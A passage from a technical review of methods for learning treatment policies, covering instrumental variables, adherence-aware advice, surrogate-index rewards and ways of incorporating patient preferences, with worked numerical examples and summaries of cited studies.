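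The weaker assumption can easily fail. Suppose 100 patients have identical records. Eighty are robust, gain 5 points from the drug and take it with or without a call. The other 20 are frail in a way the records don't show, and would lose 10 points if they took the drug. None of them takes it without a call, but half do if called. Phoning everyone raises uptake from 80% to 90% and lowers average health by 1 point, so the formula gives an effect of −10.

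A program that applied this figure to all 100 patients would wrongly recommend against the drug. They would gain 2 points on average if they all took it, so a doctor who had to treat all of them or none should treat all of them. But the clinic should stop phoning them, because the calls change the behaviour only of people the drug harms.

The experiment therefore gives the wrong answer about what these patients should take, but the clinic can still use it to decide whether to encourage them. Learning whom to encourage requires much weaker assumptions than learning what to prescribe, because the clinic can compare the later health of phoned and unphoned patients of each kind. The difference is the effect of phoning them, whether it comes from the drug or from a pharmacist who notices breathlessness.

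Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen also prove that researchers can find the best treatment for the people whose behaviour encouragement changes without knowing who took the treatment, provided the instrument is valid and encouragement never puts anyone off. For each kind of patient, the calls' effect on health is the change in uptake multiplied by the drug's benefit to the people they persuade. The change in uptake can't be negative, so if the calls improve health, the drug must help those people. Without data on uptake, researchers can't tell how large that benefit is or how strong the instrument is.

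The study's simulations used samples of 500 people. In one simulation, a hidden factor affected both treatment and outcome. Two standard methods, restricted to simple linear rules, chose the right treatment for only 42% to 43% of people, which is worse than choosing at random. The study's instrumental-variable methods were right for 83% to 84%. Without the hidden factor, all the methods were right for roughly 88% to 90%. On real data about whether having a third child keeps mothers out of work, the advantage of the instrumental-variable methods was small compared with the variation between samples.

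Hongxiang Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Individualized Decision Rules Using Instrumental Variable Methods*, derive one rule for settings where someone can control who gets a treatment and another for settings where they can only encourage it. The first rule needs an assumption about hidden characteristics, much as in Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen's work. Both rules can allow for a treatment that is in short supply.

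Which patients a clinic should prioritize depends on what is scarce. Suppose a drug benefits older patients by 10 points and younger ones by 4, and a call raises uptake by 10 percentage points among older patients and 50 among younger ones. If the clinic has plenty of the drug but few staff to make calls, it should phone the younger patients first, because each call to them adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 points on average, compared with 0.1 × 10 = 1 point for older patients. If calls take almost no effort but the drug is scarce, it should encourage the older patients first, because each course of treatment does them more good.

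When the choice is only whether to encourage one drug, and calls and drugs are plentiful, the right decision depends on the sign of $g_m$ and not on the size of the change in uptake. When choosing between several drugs, the policy must account for how adherence differs between them. For the patients whom X bothers, recommending Y is better even though taking X would be better than taking Y.

### The best decision can be bad advice

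Treatment for a long-term illness involves many decisions, and someone who follows today's advice may ignore the next piece. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, by Julien Grand-Clément and Jean Pauphilet, describes this with a simple mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{carried out}} = \theta\,\pi_{\text{recommended}} + (1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{usual}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the adherence level, between 0 and 1. If $\theta$ is 0.7, the person making the decision follows the recommendation 70% of the time and otherwise does what she would have done without it. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's account, that person is mainly a clinician, and her usual policy is current medical practice. The same equation could describe a patient with her own habits, but a designer would first have to find out what they are.

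Suppose a doctor usually prescribes tablets, which are worth 10 points to the patient. A new injection is worth 12 points if the doctor adjusts the dose at the second visit and only 2 points if she doesn't. She isn't used to the injection, so she won't adjust the dose unless she follows advice to do so. With perfect adherence, the best plan is to recommend the injection and then the adjustment. With partial adherence, the expected result of that advice is

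$$\theta\,[\,12\theta + 2(1-\theta)\,] + 10(1-\theta) = 10 - 8\theta + 10\theta^2$$

| Adherence level $\theta$ | Recommend the injection, then the adjustment | Recommend tablets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.3 | 10 |
| 40% | 8.4 | 10 |
| 70% | 9.3 | 10 |
| 90% | 10.9 | 10 |
| 100% | 12.0 | 10 |

Recommending the injection is better only if the doctor follows more than 80% of recommendations. Below that level, too many patients start the injection and never get the right dose. Raising adherence from 10% to 40% makes patients worse off, because more of them start the injection and their follow-up improves too little to make up for it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that at any adherence level between 0% and 100%, advice designed for perfect adherence can do worse than usual practice by an arbitrarily large margin.

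Their solution is to plan for the lapses. In the notation used earlier, the program solves

$$V(s) = \theta \max_a Q(s,a) + (1-\theta)\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{usual}}}\big[Q(s,a)\big], \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

$V(s)$ is the expected return from a patient in state $s$ when the doctor follows only some of the advice. Ordinary training is the special case where $\theta = 1$. The program still recommends the action with the highest $Q$, but $Q$ now accounts for the chance that the doctor will ignore later advice. If today's choice had no effect on later visits, the same recommendation would be best at every value of $\theta$. The choice between drugs X and Y did depend on adherence, even though it was a single choice, because patients were more likely to take one drug than the other. An extension of the model lets $\theta$ vary between actions in this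 way.

If the program estimates everything else accurately, adjusted advice never does worse on average than usual practice, and its expected result never falls as $\theta$ rises. If a designer knows only a range for $\theta$, the cautious choice is to plan for its lowest value. The method does not reward adherence itself, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet write that "our objective is not to increase adherence per se". In the injection example, the best advice at 70% adherence is what the doctor would have prescribed without the program.

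They also simulated a patient who moves between five levels of illness and may die. At each step, the policy recommends a low, medium or high dose. The reward is 20 for a low dose, 15 for medium, 10 for high and 0 after death, which favors keeping the patient alive on the lowest doses possible. With perfect adherence, the best policy recommends a low dose in the two mildest states and a high dose in the other three. They then measured how much return is lost under partial adherence by using this policy instead of adjusted advice.

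| Usual practice | Largest loss from ignoring partial adherence | Adherence at which no adjustment is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Always a low dose | 6.52% | 82% or more |
| Always a medium dose | 0.97% | 51% or more |
| Always a high dose | Close to 0% | 20% or more |

This is probably because a doctor who falls back on a low dose leaves a very sick patient undertreated, whereas one who falls back on a high dose mostly makes treatment harsher than necessary. The exact percentages depend on an invented patient, but they suggest that a designer should find out what people do when they ignore the advice, as well as how often they ignore it.

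The model's main weakness is that it treats lapses as unrelated to whether the advice suits the patient. A doctor may override a recommendation because the patient looks worse than her test results, and a patient may stop a drug because it isn't helping her. Such lapses do less harm than the model predicts, and some do good. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet acknowledge that people may have information the program lacks, and leave richer models to later work. Until a model includes that information, the conclusion that higher adherence never hurts won't apply to patients like the frail ones above.

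The adherence level is also hard to measure. If the advice matches what the doctor would have done anyway, her decision doesn't show whether she follows advice. Estimates of $\theta$ must therefore come from cases where the advice differs from what she would have done, and doctors may be more sceptical of advice in those cases.

### Saying nothing

*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) lets adherence depend on both the situation and the advice, and gives the program the option of making no recommendation. A fixed penalty, $\beta$, is subtracted from the reward each time the program gives advice. The program then advises only where good advice from that point on is worth at least $\beta$ more than leaving the person alone. It gives no advice when the person is already doing well, or when they are doing badly but are very unlikely to follow it.

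Chen and colleagues' method for learning adherence starts by assuming that people follow all advice, and lowers its estimates as they decline some of it. This works because higher adherence never reduces the best achievable result, as they prove, so overestimating adherence also means overestimating that result. The method tries advice that looks promising and drops it if too few people follow it.

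Such a penalty could stop an app from pestering people for little benefit. But the adherence probabilities are fixed, so in the model a tenth reminder is as likely to work as the first. In practice, repeated suggestions lose their effect, as they did in HeartSteps.

### When advice uses up a patient's patience

Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, model a patient's capacity to engage with treatment as a number, $x$, that changes from day to day. Both the advice she gets and her response to it affect this number. For an app with one possible recommendation, the model is

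$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,u_t + c\,d_t + w_t, \qquad \Pr(d_t = 1 \mid u_t = 1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x_t+\mu)}}$$

Here $u_t$ is 1 if the app makes the recommendation on day $t$, and $d_t$ is 1 if the patient follows it. The number $a$ sets how much of today's capacity carries over to tomorrow, $b$ is the effect of receiving the recommendation, $c$ is the effect of following it, and $w_t$ is random variation. A higher $\mu$ means the recommendation is easier to follow.

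Suppose $a$ is 0.8, $b$ is −0.5, $c$ is 0.3 and $\mu$ is 0, and that a patient's capacity today is 0, so she has a 50% chance of following a recommendation. Leaving out random variation, her chance tomorrow is 50% if the app makes no recommendation today, 45% if it makes one she follows and 38% if it makes one she ignores. This patient finds the exercise tiring and the prompts annoying, so the app should give her days off. If $c$ were 0.8, following the recommendation would raise her chance tomorrow to 57%. The app would then have a reason to prompt her on days when she is likely to respond, because following one recommendation would make her more likely to follow the next.

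With several possible recommendations, the reward on each day is

$$r_t = \sum_i \rho_i\, d_{t,i} - \frac{\beta}{1+e^{-(\beta_0 - x_t)}}$$

The policy receives a fixed reward, $\rho_i$, each time the patient follows recommendation $i$. Pulick and colleagues assume that clinical guidance can supply these values. The reward's second term is a penalty that grows as the patient's capacity falls, a proxy for the risk that she gives up on the app.

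Those values determine whether the reward is for health or for compliance. Suppose the app can suggest a short stretch or a brisk walk. The stretch adds 1 point of health and a patient does it 90% of the time when it is suggested, while the walk adds 5 points and she does it 30% of the time. If the policy earns 1 for either, the expected reward is 0.9 for the stretch and 0.3 for the walk, so it suggests the stretch. If it earns 1 for the stretch and 5 for the walk, the expected rewards are 0.9 and 1.5, so it suggests the walk. When each $\rho_i$ equals the health gain, the first part of the reward is the familiar $p \cdot g$, summed over time.

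Even well-chosen amounts can fail to match the health benefit, because they are the same every day. The third walk in an afternoon probably does less good than the first, and a walk on an inflamed knee may do harm, but the policy receives 5 points each time. The model also doesn't allow $\rho_i$ to be negative, so the policy never receives more when a patient wisely ignores bad advice than when the patient follows it. A designer could reduce these errors by letting the amounts depend on the patient's condition, or by removing unsuitable recommendations before the policy chooses.

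The penalty also needs to be set carefully, because if $\beta$ is very large, the policy can score highest by requiring almost nothing of the patient. This keeps her engaged with an app that no longer helps her much.

Pulick and colleagues tested their learning method on synthetic patients they created from the data of a trial that encouraged office workers to sit less. On a measure that concentrates on the worst results, the method's losses were two to three times smaller than those of the next-best method. For some types of patient, simpler methods that ignored long-term effects did well enough. The tests don't show how real patients would respond. The model also assumes that the app can measure capacity every day by asking the patient questions, but someone who is tired of the app may well stop answering those questions first.

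### Predicted adherence in a real treatment choice

Langevin's hepatitis C study applies the same general idea to a choice between real drugs. It multiplied each drug's estimated effect on the chance of a cure by the patient's predicted adherence. Adherence therefore affects the recommendation, but the policy is not rewarded for adherence itself.

The adherence model has two parts. The first predicts whether a patient will finish the course, and the second predicts how much she will take if she doesn't. The drug's estimated effect is one of the first part's inputs, because patients may persist with a treatment they expect to work.

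Only 63 of 745 courses of treatment were incomplete, so the model had few examples of non-completion to learn from. Its first part explained about 7% of the variation in who finished. Of the 68 patients prescribed Mavyret, only one failed to complete it, and that patient never started. This is weak evidence for using predicted adherence to decide who should get Mavyret.

The study also examined which drugs would be worth their price. With predicted adherence included, the rule could have saved 2.5 to 4.5 million Canadian dollars among the treated patients, depending on how much a health system would pay for a higher chance of cure. It would also have produced up to about six more cures than the drugs they actually received. Most of the saving came from a group with roughly an 80% chance of clearing the virus without treatment, so it had little to do with adherence. If left untreated, those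 patients could also infect other people while they wait.

A health system that ignored cost could have cured about 28 more of the treated patients by spending an extra 1.5 million dollars. These estimates come from past records and depend on Langevin's assumption that, within each group of similar patients, neither the choice of drug nor adherence is related to how well a patient would respond. That assumption could be wrong because side effects are linked to stopping early.

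### Rewarding a forecast of health

Hepatitis treatment lasts weeks and doctors know soon afterwards whether it has worked, but the reward for a stroke-prevention policy might not be known for ten years. A designer can shorten the wait by forecasting the later outcome from early signs, including adherence, and using the forecast as the reward. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues developed this kind of forecast, which they call a surrogate index, to estimate the long-term effects of programmes. *The Surrogate Index* (2019) showed that employment rates in the first year and a half after a Californian job-training scheme could have predicted its effect on employment over nine years.

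The designer first takes older records that contain both the early signs and the eventual outcome, and fits a model of one from the other:

$$\text{index}(x, m) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid X = x,\, M = m\,]$$

Here $x$ is what the clinic knows about the patient at the start, $m$ is the set of early signs (such as refills, blood pressure and side effects at three months), and $Y$ is her health years later. The policy then treats new patients, and its reward for each one is the index calculated from her early signs.

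Suppose older records show the following stroke rates over ten years.

| Early signs at three months | Patients who had a stroke |
|---|---|
| Takes tablets, blood pressure controlled | 4% |
| Takes tablets, blood pressure not controlled | 9% |
| Misses tablets, blood pressure controlled | 5% |
| Misses tablets, blood pressure not controlled | 10% |

One programme gets 20 patients with uncontrolled blood pressure to take their tablets, but their blood pressure doesn't improve. The index predicts that this will prevent 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 strokes. Another programme switches 10 patients who already take their tablets to a better drug that controls their blood pressure, and the index predicts that this will prevent 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 strokes. A reward for adherence would favour the first programme and give the second no credit.

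The index is only as reliable as the link between the early signs and the outcome. In this example, people who take their tablets have a stroke rate 1 percentage point lower than people with the same blood pressure who don't, but this may be the healthy adherer effect. If it is, the first programme prevents no strokes, yet the policy is still rewarded for choosing it. The surrogate paradox can therefore affect a forecast as well as a simple count of refills.

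A treatment may also change the outcome in ways that don't show up in the early signs. A drug that controls blood pressure but slowly damages the kidneys would have a high index at three months. The designer can add the choice of drug to the forecast, so that good adherence to a strong drug and good adherence to a weak one can lead to different predictions. But older records contain no data on the long-term effects of a drug that nobody was taking at the time.

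The forecast can also go out of date. If newer stroke prevention lowers everyone's risk, missed tablets may matter less than they did in the older records. A learned policy can also weaken the link between the signs and health, because training favours any action that raises the index, including those that improve the signs without improving health. For example, automatic refills would make patients look more adherent even if they didn't take the tablets.

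A designer can check for these failures by randomly assigning patients to the policy or to usual care and following both groups until their health outcomes are known. If the policy raises the index but doesn't improve health, the forecast needs correcting. In the years before those results come in, signs closer to the disease, such as blood pressure, should usually get more weight in the forecast than refills. Even these signs can mislead, as they did with the drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths.

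## How are patients' preferences put into the reward?

A reward based on a single health score either ignores a side effect such as nausea or gives it the same weight for every patient, chosen by the designer. To account for differences in patients' preferences, the designer needs at least two outcomes and a number for how much each patient values one relative to the other.

### One weight and two treatments

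The simplest such reward is a weighted sum:

$$r = \delta\cdot\text{relief} + (1-\delta)\cdot\text{tolerability}$$

The preference weight, $\delta$, is 1 for a patient who cares only about symptom relief and 0 for one who cares only about how tolerable the treatment is. Both outcomes are scored from 0 to 100, and higher is better. For example, treatment A might score 80 for relief and 40 for tolerability, while treatment B scores 60 for relief and 70 for tolerability.

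Choosing A over B gains 20 points of relief but loses 30 points of tolerability. This is worthwhile if $20\delta$ is more than $30(1-\delta)$, which requires the weight on relief, $\delta$, to be above 0.6. If half the patients have a weight of 0.9 and half have 0.3, the scores are as follows.

| Patients | Treatment A | Treatment B | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.9 | 76 | 61 | A |
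| Weight of 0.3 | 52 | 67 | B |
| Average | 64 | 64 | Neither |

Giving everyone either drug yields an average of 64. Matching treatments to patients raises the average to (76 + 67) / 2 = 71.5. The two groups respond identically to each drug, so the whole 7.5-point gain comes from knowing what patients want.

The weights can also make stopping a treatment count as a good result. Suppose going without treatment scores 0 for relief and 100 for tolerability. For a patient with a weight of 0.3 on relief, the reward is then 70 for no treatment, 67 for B and 52 for A. If her doctor prescribes A and she stops taking it, the reward rises by 18 points, whereas a reward for adherence would fall.

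### The best treatment for every weight

When training a policy, a designer rarely knows how much weight patients give each outcome. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy avoid this problem in *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis* by finding the best policy for every possible weighting at once.

At the last visit, each treatment's score is a straight line in $\delta$: $40 + 40\delta$ for treatment A and $70 - 10\delta$ for treatment B. The best available score follows B's line up to 0.6 and A's line after that, so it has a kink at 0.6. To plan the previous visit, the program averages the kinked lines for all the states the patient might be in next. If she is equally likely to reach a state with a kink at 0.6 or one with a kink at 0.3, the average has both kinks. The program repeats this for each earlier visit.

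In the worst case, the number of kinks grows very quickly, reaching about 15 million with 1,290 patients, three treatments and three decisions. In tests on data of that size, Lizotte and colleagues found about 3,000, and the computation took under seven seconds.

The result is a range of weights for which each treatment is best, which a doctor can present to the patient as a trade. In schizophrenia, for example, one patient may care most about having fewer symptoms and another about functioning in daily life. Lizotte and colleagues give the example of advising a patient to take a certain treatment if she would give up as many as seven points of symptom reduction for one point of better functioning. The patient must still know whether she would accept that trade, though she doesn't have to come up with a number herself.

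### Offering more than one treatment

In *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes*, Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson (2018) do not weight the outcomes against each other. Their rule can recommend several treatments and leave the choice to the doctor and patient. The designer only has to specify how large a difference matters on each outcome. Between two treatments, the rule recommends only one if that treatment is meaningfully better on at least one outcome and not meaningfully worse on the other. Otherwise it recommends both.

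With a threshold of 5 points for each outcome, the rule would offer both A and B, because A is 20 points better on relief and 30 points worse on tolerability. If A were only 3 points worse on tolerability, the rule would recommend A alone. The rule also offers both A and B when neither is meaningfully better on either outcome, so a doctor needs to know which of the two reasons applies.

Laber and colleagues applied the rule to records from a large schizophrenia trial. One analysis compared olanzapine with three other drugs in 295 patients who had stopped their first drug because of side effects. The outcomes were symptoms and body mass index, both converted to percentiles. For a patient in the middle of the range, olanzapine was about 6.5 points better on symptoms and 8 points worse on body mass index. Both differences exceeded the 5-point threshold, and the rule offered both options to every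 patient. By the same figures, a weighted sum of the two outcomes would favour olanzapine for a patient whose weight on symptoms is above about 0.55.

The rule gave a clearer recommendation for patients whose first drug hadn't worked. Clozapine was almost 19 points better on symptoms and only about 2 points worse on body mass index, so the rule recommended clozapine alone for most of these patients. It offered both options to the leanest quarter, for whom weight gain would be worse. This analysis included only 56 patients.

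Decisions at the start of treatment are harder because the best choice depends on what the patient will choose later. Laber and colleagues keep a first treatment on the list if any sensible later plan would support it. In the schizophrenia trial, their program had to check 61,659 later plans. This preserves patients' choices but makes long lists more likely.

In simulations, Laber and colleagues compared their set-valued rule with policies that used one weight for every patient. When many patients faced a real trade-off, a policy with even a slightly wrong weight could do almost as badly as always picking the worse treatment on the list. The set-valued rule did better, but only on the assumption that the doctor would choose the better listed treatment 75% of the time. When most patients face a trade-off, the rule eliminates few options, and its advantage comes mostly from that assumption.

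The rule also can't offer trade-offs involving things nobody measured. Laber and colleagues reanalysed a depression trial to compare a drug alone with the drug plus talking therapy, using depression and physical functioning as the outcomes. The rule listed the combination for almost everyone and recommended the drug alone for only five patients. The therapy involved up to two clinic visits a week, which they describe as a substantial burden, but burden wasn't one of the outcomes, so the recommendations didn't account for patients who couldn't take the time off work.

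In its review of earlier work, *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (Templin, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that lists every treatment whose expected return is close to the best. If the return is survival, patients can then choose the listed treatment with the fewest side effects. But they can't give up a substantial chance of survival for a more comfortable life, because a treatment that lowered survival that much would not be listed.

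### Estimating a hidden weight

A questionnaire offers another way to find the weight. In 2018 Butler and colleagues published a method that treats a patient's preference as a hidden number and estimates it from yes-or-no answers. Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, describe this method and extend it. The chance that a patient with hidden preference $h$ answers yes to question $l$ is

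$$\Pr(W_l = 1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_{l0} + \alpha_{l1}h)}}$$

where $\alpha_{l0}$ sets how often people say yes in general and $\alpha_{l1}$ sets how strongly the answer depends on the preference. In one of Zhong and Wang's simulated questionnaires, 16% of patients with $h = -1$ would say yes to the seventh question, compared with 99% of those with $h = 1$. For the sixth question the figures are 56% and 64%. An answer to the seventh question therefore reveals a lot about the patient's preference, and an answer to the sixth reveals very little. The program estimates the question coefficients and the patients' preferences together, by alternating between the two until they settle.

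Butler's method covers one decision between two treatments, while *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for any fixed number of decisions and outcomes. Each patient has weights that add up to 1, such as 0.5 for pain, 0.3 for physical function and 0.2 for mood. The weights stay the same throughout treatment, and each new questionnaire or satisfaction rating improves the estimate of them. Zitovsky and colleagues designed their simulations around a real two-stage trial for chronic low back pain. They also derived limits on how much worse a policy can perform when the patient's weights are uncertain.

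APP-RL lets the weight change between stages. Its reward at each stage is

$$U(F,S;H) = \Phi(H)\,F + \{1-\Phi(H)\}\,S$$

Here $F$ is how well the treatment works, $S$ is a toxicity score (higher means less toxic), and $H$ is the hidden preference at that stage. $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1. A preference of 0 gives a weight of 0.5, and a preference of 1 gives about 0.84. The program adds up the rewards across stages and works backwards from the last stage, fitting a decision tree at each stage.

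For this to work, Zhong and Wang have to assume that the hidden preference is independent of the treatment given and of how the patient would do on each treatment, once the program has taken account of the patient's clinical history and questionnaire answers:

$$H \perp \big(A,\; F^{*}(a),\; S^{*}(a)\big) \;\big|\; \text{history, answers}$$

The assumption lets the program estimate preferences and treatment effects separately and then multiply them. Zitovsky and colleagues make a similar assumption. But the first assumption conflicts with the original reason for including preferences in treatment policies, which was that preferences help predict compliance. If patients who care more about relief take more of their doses, their preferences will also predict how well the treatment works for them.

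Suppose all patients have identical histories and questionnaire answers, but half give relief a weight of 0.9 and half give it 0.3. The first half take every dose of A and score 100 for relief. The others skip doses and score 60. The average relief is 80 and the average weight is 0.6, so the program calculates a value of 64 for A, the same as for B. The true average for A is 70, because the patients who value relief more also get more of it. A questionnaire detailed enough to tell the two groups apart would solve the problem. Zhong and Wang say that designers can also relax the assumption, but that this makes the models more complicated.

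In simulations with one decision and two treatments, APP-RL picked the best treatment for 87% of patients when trained on 300 people and 97% when trained on 1,000, compared with 71% and 77% for Butler's method. The setup favoured APP-RL because the true rule was a decision tree and Butler's method used linear models. With two stages and three treatments at each, APP-RL got both choices right for 82% to 94% of patients; random guessing would do so for about 11%.

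These results provide little evidence about whether the method can match treatments to preferences, because the best treatment in the one-stage simulations depended only on patients' clinical characteristics. Zhong and Wang's fitted trees also divided patients by clinical characteristics, and used preferences only to score the outcomes. Two patients with the same characteristics but weights of 0.9 and 0.3 would get the same recommendation, so the average in the example of A and B would stay at 64. To gain the other 7.5 points, a designer has to let the tree divide patients by their estimated weights as well.

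### Inferring preferences from choices and notes

Asking patients takes time, so some researchers try to work out the weights from records of what people did.

Luckett, Laber and Kosorok (2017), in *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*, assume that doctors try to do what is best by each patient's own values and sometimes fail. They estimate how a treatment affects two outcomes. For each possible weighting of those outcomes, they work out which treatment would be best for each patient and compare it with what the doctor prescribed. They choose the weighting that best explains the prescriptions and also estimate how often doctors chose the best treatment.

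They applied this to records of people with bipolar disorder, for whom antidepressants may relieve depression but can also set off mania. The simplest version of the model gave depression a weight of 0.115 and mania a weight of 0.885. It also estimated that doctors had chosen the better of two options for 40% of patients, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

That result is hard to reconcile with the assumption that doctors were trying to follow those weights. It can occur because, in the simplest version, the fit improves as agreement moves away from 50% in either direction. If one weight agrees with 40 of 100 prescriptions and another with 55, the program selects the first. A designer could prevent this by making the model assume that doctors are right more than half the time.

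The weights were also unstable. When Luckett and colleagues replaced mania with a side-effect score, the average weight on depression was 0.798, 0.034 or 0.239, depending on which parts of the model could vary between patients. All three versions appeared to improve on the doctors' choices by 6% to 9%, but they measured each version's improvement using the weights that version had inferred.

Inverse reinforcement learning finds the reward that would make observed decisions look sensible. When those decisions come from clinicians, even a stable estimate of the reward would reflect what doctors thought patients wanted, mixed with habit, local protocols and what insurers would pay for. The gap between that estimate and patients' own preferences is widest in intensive care, where many patients are sedated. *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*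 (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) uses a reward with seven components whose weights add up to 1. Because the weights come from clinicians' decisions, they describe clinicians' priorities.

Patients' own behaviour seems a better source of their preferences. Snoswell, Snoswell and Ye (2024), in *Eliciting patient preferences and predicting behaviour using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used 1,026 records of patients' dealings with an immunology clinic in Brisbane. They inferred a slight overall preference (0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1) for video appointments over in-person visits.

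In the model, the clinic chose the type of appointment and patients decided only whether to attend. Patients who needed an interpreter seemed to prefer coming in person, which the paper suggests may be because it is hard to set up a video call without an interpreter in the room. If so, the model's estimate reflects an obstacle rather than a preference. Private patients had the strongest preference for video, but there were only eight of them. For patients overall, the model predicted slightly more missed appointments by video than in person, although according to its abstract, the paper's results agree with evidence that offering video reduces missed appointments.

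Doctors' notes contain more detail than their prescriptions. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, had a language model read hospital discharge summaries and rate each patient's course from 1 to 5. They then trained a reward for a policy that sets fluids and blood-pressure drugs in sepsis, using 25,370 intensive-care stays. For two patients $i$ and $j$ with total rewards $R_i$ and $R_j$, the model takes the chance that $i$ had the better course to be

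$$\Pr(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}}$$

Training adjusts the reward at each step until patients with higher ratings tend to have higher total rewards. It gives more weight to pairs of patients whose ratings are far apart and whose notes contain more information about sepsis.

When doctors' decisions were closer to the resulting policy, patients spent more days free of organ support and came out of shock sooner. Closeness to this policy was linked with survival about as strongly as closeness to policies trained with survival as the reward. Tan and colleagues found similar patterns in Dutch records. These associations are retrospective and may partly reflect how ill the patients were. The policy tends to recommend modest doses, so treatment would often differ most from it when patients got worse and doctors gave them higher doses. The analysis adjusted only for severity at the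 start.

In this method, "preference" means a ranking of patients' courses based on instructions the researchers wrote. The language model is instructed to give a 3 to patients who survive with a very poor outcome, and to lean strongly towards a 3 if the patient moves to hospice care or has a plan not to escalate treatment. Patients who recover with significant lasting problems get a 4. Someone who asked for comfort care and received it therefore counts as a worse result than someone who wanted it but was treated until she could leave hospital. Three clinicians rated 150 of the summaries and agreed closely with the language model, but they used the same definitions, so their agreement doesn't show that patients would accept those definitions.

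### When patients and doctors disagree

Patients and doctors can want different things from the same drug. Templin and colleagues cite a survey that asked both groups to weigh six features of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Patients ranked how the drug is taken and how often it is taken second and third, behind the risk of liver damage, while doctors and other providers ranked these two features last.

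PiPrO, the system that Templin and colleagues propose, represents this disagreement with a single number, $\alpha$, that sets how much the patients' side counts. A language model turns each case into two numerical descriptions, one from the community's point of view and one from the physician's. A small network makes a prediction from each, and the system blends them:

$$\text{score} = \alpha\cdot\text{community} + (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{physician}$$

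The system learns $\alpha$ from feedback. In a simulation of 10,000 cases, Templin and colleagues randomly flipped some of the community's answers and biased the physicians' feedback towards predicting good adherence. Flipping more of the community's answers moved $\alpha$ towards the physicians, and increasing the physicians' bias moved it towards the community. If only one side was unreliable, $\alpha$ tended to go almost all the way to the other. Predictions were most accurate when $\alpha$ was between about 0.4 and 0.6, so learning $\alpha$ from approval made them less accurate than a fixed value in that range would have.

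PiPrO predicts an outcome such as adherence but doesn't choose treatments, and it uses one value of $\alpha$ for everyone. A more basic problem is that it treats disagreement as a question of whose feedback is more reliable. In the cholesterol survey, the two sides cared about different features of the drugs, and neither was mistaken about them. Feedback about accuracy can't settle which features should count.

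Suppose a policy uses the same kind of blend to choose between A and B. If the patient's weight on relief is 0.3 and her doctor's is 0.9, the blended weight is $0.3\alpha + 0.9(1-\alpha)$. The blend favours B only if this weight is below 0.6, which requires $\alpha$ to be above 0.5. Whoever sets $\alpha$ therefore chooses the treatment, and whether the doctor's priorities should count at all is an ethical question.

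None of the studies in this table treated patients according to its rule.

| Study | Where the preferences come from | What the researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Laber and colleagues | The doctor and patient choose from a list | Simulations and records from two trials |
| Zitovsky and colleagues | Questionnaires and ratings | Simulations |
| Zhong and Wang | A questionnaire at each stage | Simulations |
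| Luckett and colleagues | Doctors' prescriptions | Simulations and bipolar disorder records |
| Snoswell and colleagues | Patients' attendance | Records from one clinic |
| Tan and colleagues | A language model's ratings of doctors' notes | Intensive-care records |
| Templin and colleagues | Community and physician feedback | Simulations |

### Missed compromises, scales and wording

A weighted sum can rule out a treatment that a sensible patient would choose. Suppose treatment C scores 70 for relief and 54 for tolerability, roughly halfway between A and B. With a weight of 0.6 on relief, C scores 63.6, while A and B each score 64. With any other weight, either A or B beats C by more. But a patient who needs at least 65 for relief to keep her job, and at least 50 for tolerability to look after her children, would want C, because only C meets both conditions.

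This problem arises only with three or more options. With only A and B, a patient prefers A exactly when their weight is above 0.6, and Luckett and colleagues cite a proof by Butler's team that a weighted sum gives the right rule for a broad class of preferences. With more options, a designer can add minimum levels to the reward or use a set-valued rule, which can list several treatments. Thresholds of 5 points would keep C on the list with A and B. Zhong and Wang suggest that future methods could similarly list every treatment that no other treatment beats on all outcomes.

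The weights can also be interpreted only alongside the scales. If the clinic rescored tolerability from 0 to 50, A would score 20 and B would score 35. The choice would then switch from B to A at a weight of about 0.43 instead of 0.6. A patient with a weight of 0.5 would get B on the old scale and A on the new one, even though her preferences and the drugs' effects were the same. Percentiles, which Laber and colleagues used, have a similar weakness, because a patient's score depends on who else was in the trial.

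For this reason, asking a patient how important relief is on a scale from 0 to 1 isn't much use. It is better to describe what 20 points of relief and 30 points of tolerability would mean in her daily life and ask which she would rather have. This also helps if a point is worth more on some parts of the scale than on others, as when going from severe to moderate pain matters more to her than going from mild pain to none.

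A patient's answer may depend on how the clinic words the question. A question about being free of pain and one about putting up with nausea can describe the same trade-off but get different answers. The questionnaire methods allow for this by giving each question its own coefficients, but the coefficients apply only to the wording used to estimate them. In Zhong and Wang's simulated questionnaire, 78% of patients with a preference of 0 would say yes to the seventh question. If a loose translation cut that to 50% and the old coefficients were kept, the program would underestimate how much those patients cared about relief.

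Such errors matter less when the patient's true weight is close to 0.6, the point where the better treatment changes. A patient with a true weight of 0.55 loses only 2.5 points if she gets A instead of B, while one with a true weight of 0.9 loses 15 if she gets B instead of A. A clinic can therefore ask the question in two or three ways and check whether the answers all fall on the same side of 0.6. If they do, the exact weight doesn't change the choice. If they don't, the doctor should show her both treatments and discuss them with her.

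### When priorities change

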